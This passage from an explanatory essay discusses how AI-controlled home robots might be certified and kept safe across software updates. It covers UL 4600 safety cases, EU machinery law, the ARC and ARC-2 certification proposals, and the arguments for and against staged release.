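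UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. These are measurements tied to particular claims, including measurements from use, that show when a claim may no longer be true. The home robot's safety case might include this invented claim:

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When carrying something hotter than 50 °C, the robot comes within 1 m of a child on fewer than one trip in 1,000 |
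| Reasoning | A sensor in the gripper measures heat, a detector looks for children, and a separate controller stops the robot in time |
| Evidence | The robot kept its distance in 3,000 trials with moving child-sized dummies in many different rooms |
| Assumption | The robot detects real children as reliably as dummies, and the rooms resemble customers' homes |
| Field indicator | The share of hot trips on which a child came within 1 m |

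The 3,000 trials support the claim because, by the rule of three, they put the upper bound on the rate of close approaches at one in 1,000. If the fleet makes 10,000 trips carrying hot objects in a month, about ten close approaches would be consistent with the claim. Twenty would be strong evidence against it, since robots exactly at the limit would have less than a 1% chance of producing that many. The company would have to investigate and probably stop the robots from carrying hot objects. A conventional certificate includes no such prediction, so nobody has agreed in advance what would prove it wrong.

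The indicator has a serious weakness if it relies on the same detector as the robot. If the detector misses a child, the robot may come too close and still record the trip as safe. The company would need a second source, such as reports of burns or recordings that some customers agree to share.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that its safety case had missed serious dangers because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A robot company writing its own safety case is tempted to make a similar assumption, and it also has a commercial reason to conclude that its robot is safe.

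EU law does not require the company to use UL 4600. The company could include a safety case in its technical documentation, but only following harmonised standards or EU common specifications would create a general presumption that the robot meets the safety requirements.

### UL 3300 and standards for AI in functional safety

UL 3300, a more conventional product standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, with requirements for hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts. The home-robot company could use a UL 3300 certificate as evidence in its safety case, for example to support a claim that the battery will not catch fire. The certificate would provide much less evidence about the controller's decisions.

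Feng and colleagues cite ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI in functional safety. It divides AI into three groups: AI that engineers can assess using existing functional-safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A large vision-language-action model used as a safety function would probably be in the last group. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so a laboratory cannot certify a robot to it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been developing a follow-up, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

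The report also considers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, as it can in a robot with a separate protective stop. Suppose the stop fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If one version of the controller relies on the stop 200,000 times a year across the fleet, the stop will fail about 20 times. If the next version takes tighter routes past people and relies on it 400,000 times, the stop will fail about 40 times, even though it is still as reliable as its certificate says.

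### When an update makes old tests void

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. The company planned monthly updates from the start, so an update would not normally count as a substantial modification, even if it made the robot more dangerous.

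The law still requires the company to cover foreseeable changes in its original risk assessment, keep its declaration of conformity up to date, and ensure that the new robots it produces remain compliant. But after most updates, the company decides which tests to repeat. If an outside body has certified the robot's person detector, the company must get that body's approval for any change to the detector that may affect its conformity. A new version of the vision-language-action model needs no such approval if it leaves the certified detector unchanged.

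The technical answer differs from the legal one. An update does not affect the battery test, and the braking test remains valid if the robot's top speed, load and brakes stay the same. Stability tests can become outdated if the new controller lifts heavy objects higher or reaches further sideways. Any retraining could change how the controller behaves around a hot pan, so the 3,000 trials in the safety case would be evidence about a model the robot no longer uses.

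Repeating those trials is feasible. At five minutes each, they would take 250 hours, or just over a day with ten robots running day and night. But to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 trials, the company would need 300,000 trials without a failure. Those would take 35 robots a month of running day and night, by which time the next version would be due.

### Certifying tasks and tracking changes: ARC and ARC-2

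In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose separate checks on the AI model, on the complete robot, and on whether a particular robot may do one type of task at one site. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be physically able to bring it, but it has no permission to give medication, so it should refuse gently and call a nurse.

Both authors work for Wybe Labs, which developed two of the proposal's schemes, one for certifying robots and one for granting permissions. The company would benefit if hospitals or regulators adopted them. Eide and Holt cite the ASIMOV-2.0 tests as evidence that such checks are needed. In those tests, every leading model had a violation rate of at least 30% on safety limits specific to a robot's body. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result supports testing the models, but it does not show that ARC's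 permissions would prevent injuries.

Under ARC, a robot first works with supervision. It would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, to earn a fairly independent role in a care institution that doesn't involve physically assisting people. It must also follow its emergency procedure reliably and have no unresolved serious incident. Experience in an institution would not count towards permission to work in a private home, where conditions vary more. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds.

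The intervention limit allows only one intervention in 400 hours, which is too few to separate good robots from bad ones reliably. If interventions are independent, a robot with twice the permitted rate would have a 41% chance of meeting the limit, and a robot exactly at the permitted rate would have a 26% chance of exceeding it. A home robot used two hours a day would take 200 days to complete 400 hours and receive at least six updates in that time.

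Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, describe how to maintain a certificate as the robot changes. They define compliance as the distance between the robot's current state *S*(*t*) and the set *B* of certified states:

Δ(*t*) = inf ‖*S*(*t*) − *b*‖, for all *b* in *B*

This is the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest certified state, and it is zero if the current state is certified. For example, if a robot is certified to carry up to 5 kg and picks up 7 kg, its distance on that measure is 2 kg. Most aspects of behaviour have no obvious scale like this. Eide and Holt accept that nobody can calculate the distance as a single number, so a monitoring system would have to track a range of indicators.

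For models that change often, ARC-2 proposes agreeing in advance what an update may alter, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. The home-robot company might be allowed to improve the robot's grip on cups if the speed, load limit and tasks stayed the same and the company repeated an agreed set of tests. A change outside those limits would require recertification. The new tests would have to include every confirmed failure that had led to the recertification.

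ARC-2 would also require a review if the robot's surroundings changed too much. For example, an old certificate could become unsuitable once a baby learns to crawl, even if the software stayed the same.

Pre-approved changes could save a lot of repeated testing, but a small measured distance does not guarantee a small change in risk. In a situation that none of the indicators cover, an update might have as abrupt an effect as turning the bottle slightly did in the simulator tests. The company would still need to test for new failures as well as old ones.

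### The case for staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new robot or software version to a small number of users and checks the results before expanding. Supporters of compulsory staging also want companies to report incidents and hours of use. They argue that a laboratory cannot reproduce enough homes to find every dangerous situation, so someone will encounter the rest after the sale, and that it is better for a fault to appear in 500 homes than in 10,000.

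Suppose the home-robot company has 10,000 robots, each used for two hours a day, and sends each update to 500 of them for a week, which gives 7,000 hours of use. If the previous version triggered two protective stops per 100 hours, the company would expect 140 stops. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 165, so 200 would be a clear reason to pause the update. Without the hours of use, the company could not tell whether 200 was high.

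The company would learn much less about rare injuries from that week. By the rule of three, 7,000 hours without an injury are compatible with as many as about 3,100 injuries a year across the fleet. Even if all 10,000 robots ran the new version for a month without an injury, the upper bound would still be about 36 a year, and the company would then replace that version. Staged release is therefore good for catching a sudden increase in common problems, but it cannot show that each monthly version rarely hurts people.

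California grants permits for driverless cars in stages. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person about 6 metres while pulling over. Three weeks later, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state could stop the cars quickly because they needed a permit to operate, but it relied on Cruise for an accurate account of what happened.

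Perlo and colleagues favour compulsory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules. Some evidence on the technology's maturity supports caution. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) checked 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. The criteria were for factories, though, and included cost and ease of integration as well as safety. The AI-assisted assessment also gave credit conservatively, so some models may have features that it did not count.

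### The case against compulsory staging and disclosure

Opponents can point to the AI Act. In the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that standards and national authorities were not ready, and that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". It postponed the high-risk rules partly because applying them on time risked a significant increase in costs. A small robot company could face the same problem if it needed approval for every update and too few laboratories could do the work. The Omnibus does not estimate the cost of the delays or compare it with the harm the rules might prevent.

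Delaying an update can also hurt people. If a robot causes 20 burns a year and an update would halve that number, a three-month wait for approval would lead to two or three avoidable burns. A sensible approval system would need a fast route for safety fixes, although a fix for one problem can cause another.

Publishing detailed reports could reveal a company's methods to competitors or show criminals how to make a robot malfunction. Publishing recordings from homes could expose people's private lives. Raw incident counts can also penalise companies that investigate complaints thoroughly, as recall counts might penalise thorough medical device makers.

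These objections are strongest against publishing recordings or having an outside laboratory repeat every test each month, and much weaker against the earlier suggestion of reporting simple counts of operating hours and protective stops for each software version. Companies could send more sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, since the Machinery Regulation already protects trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest.

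Neither side has shown how its preferred rules would affect the number of injuries from home robots. Incident reporting under the 2028 rules may provide some evidence, but it will cover only high-risk AI. A company that protects people with a laser scanner and uses a learned controller for everything else would probably not have to report.
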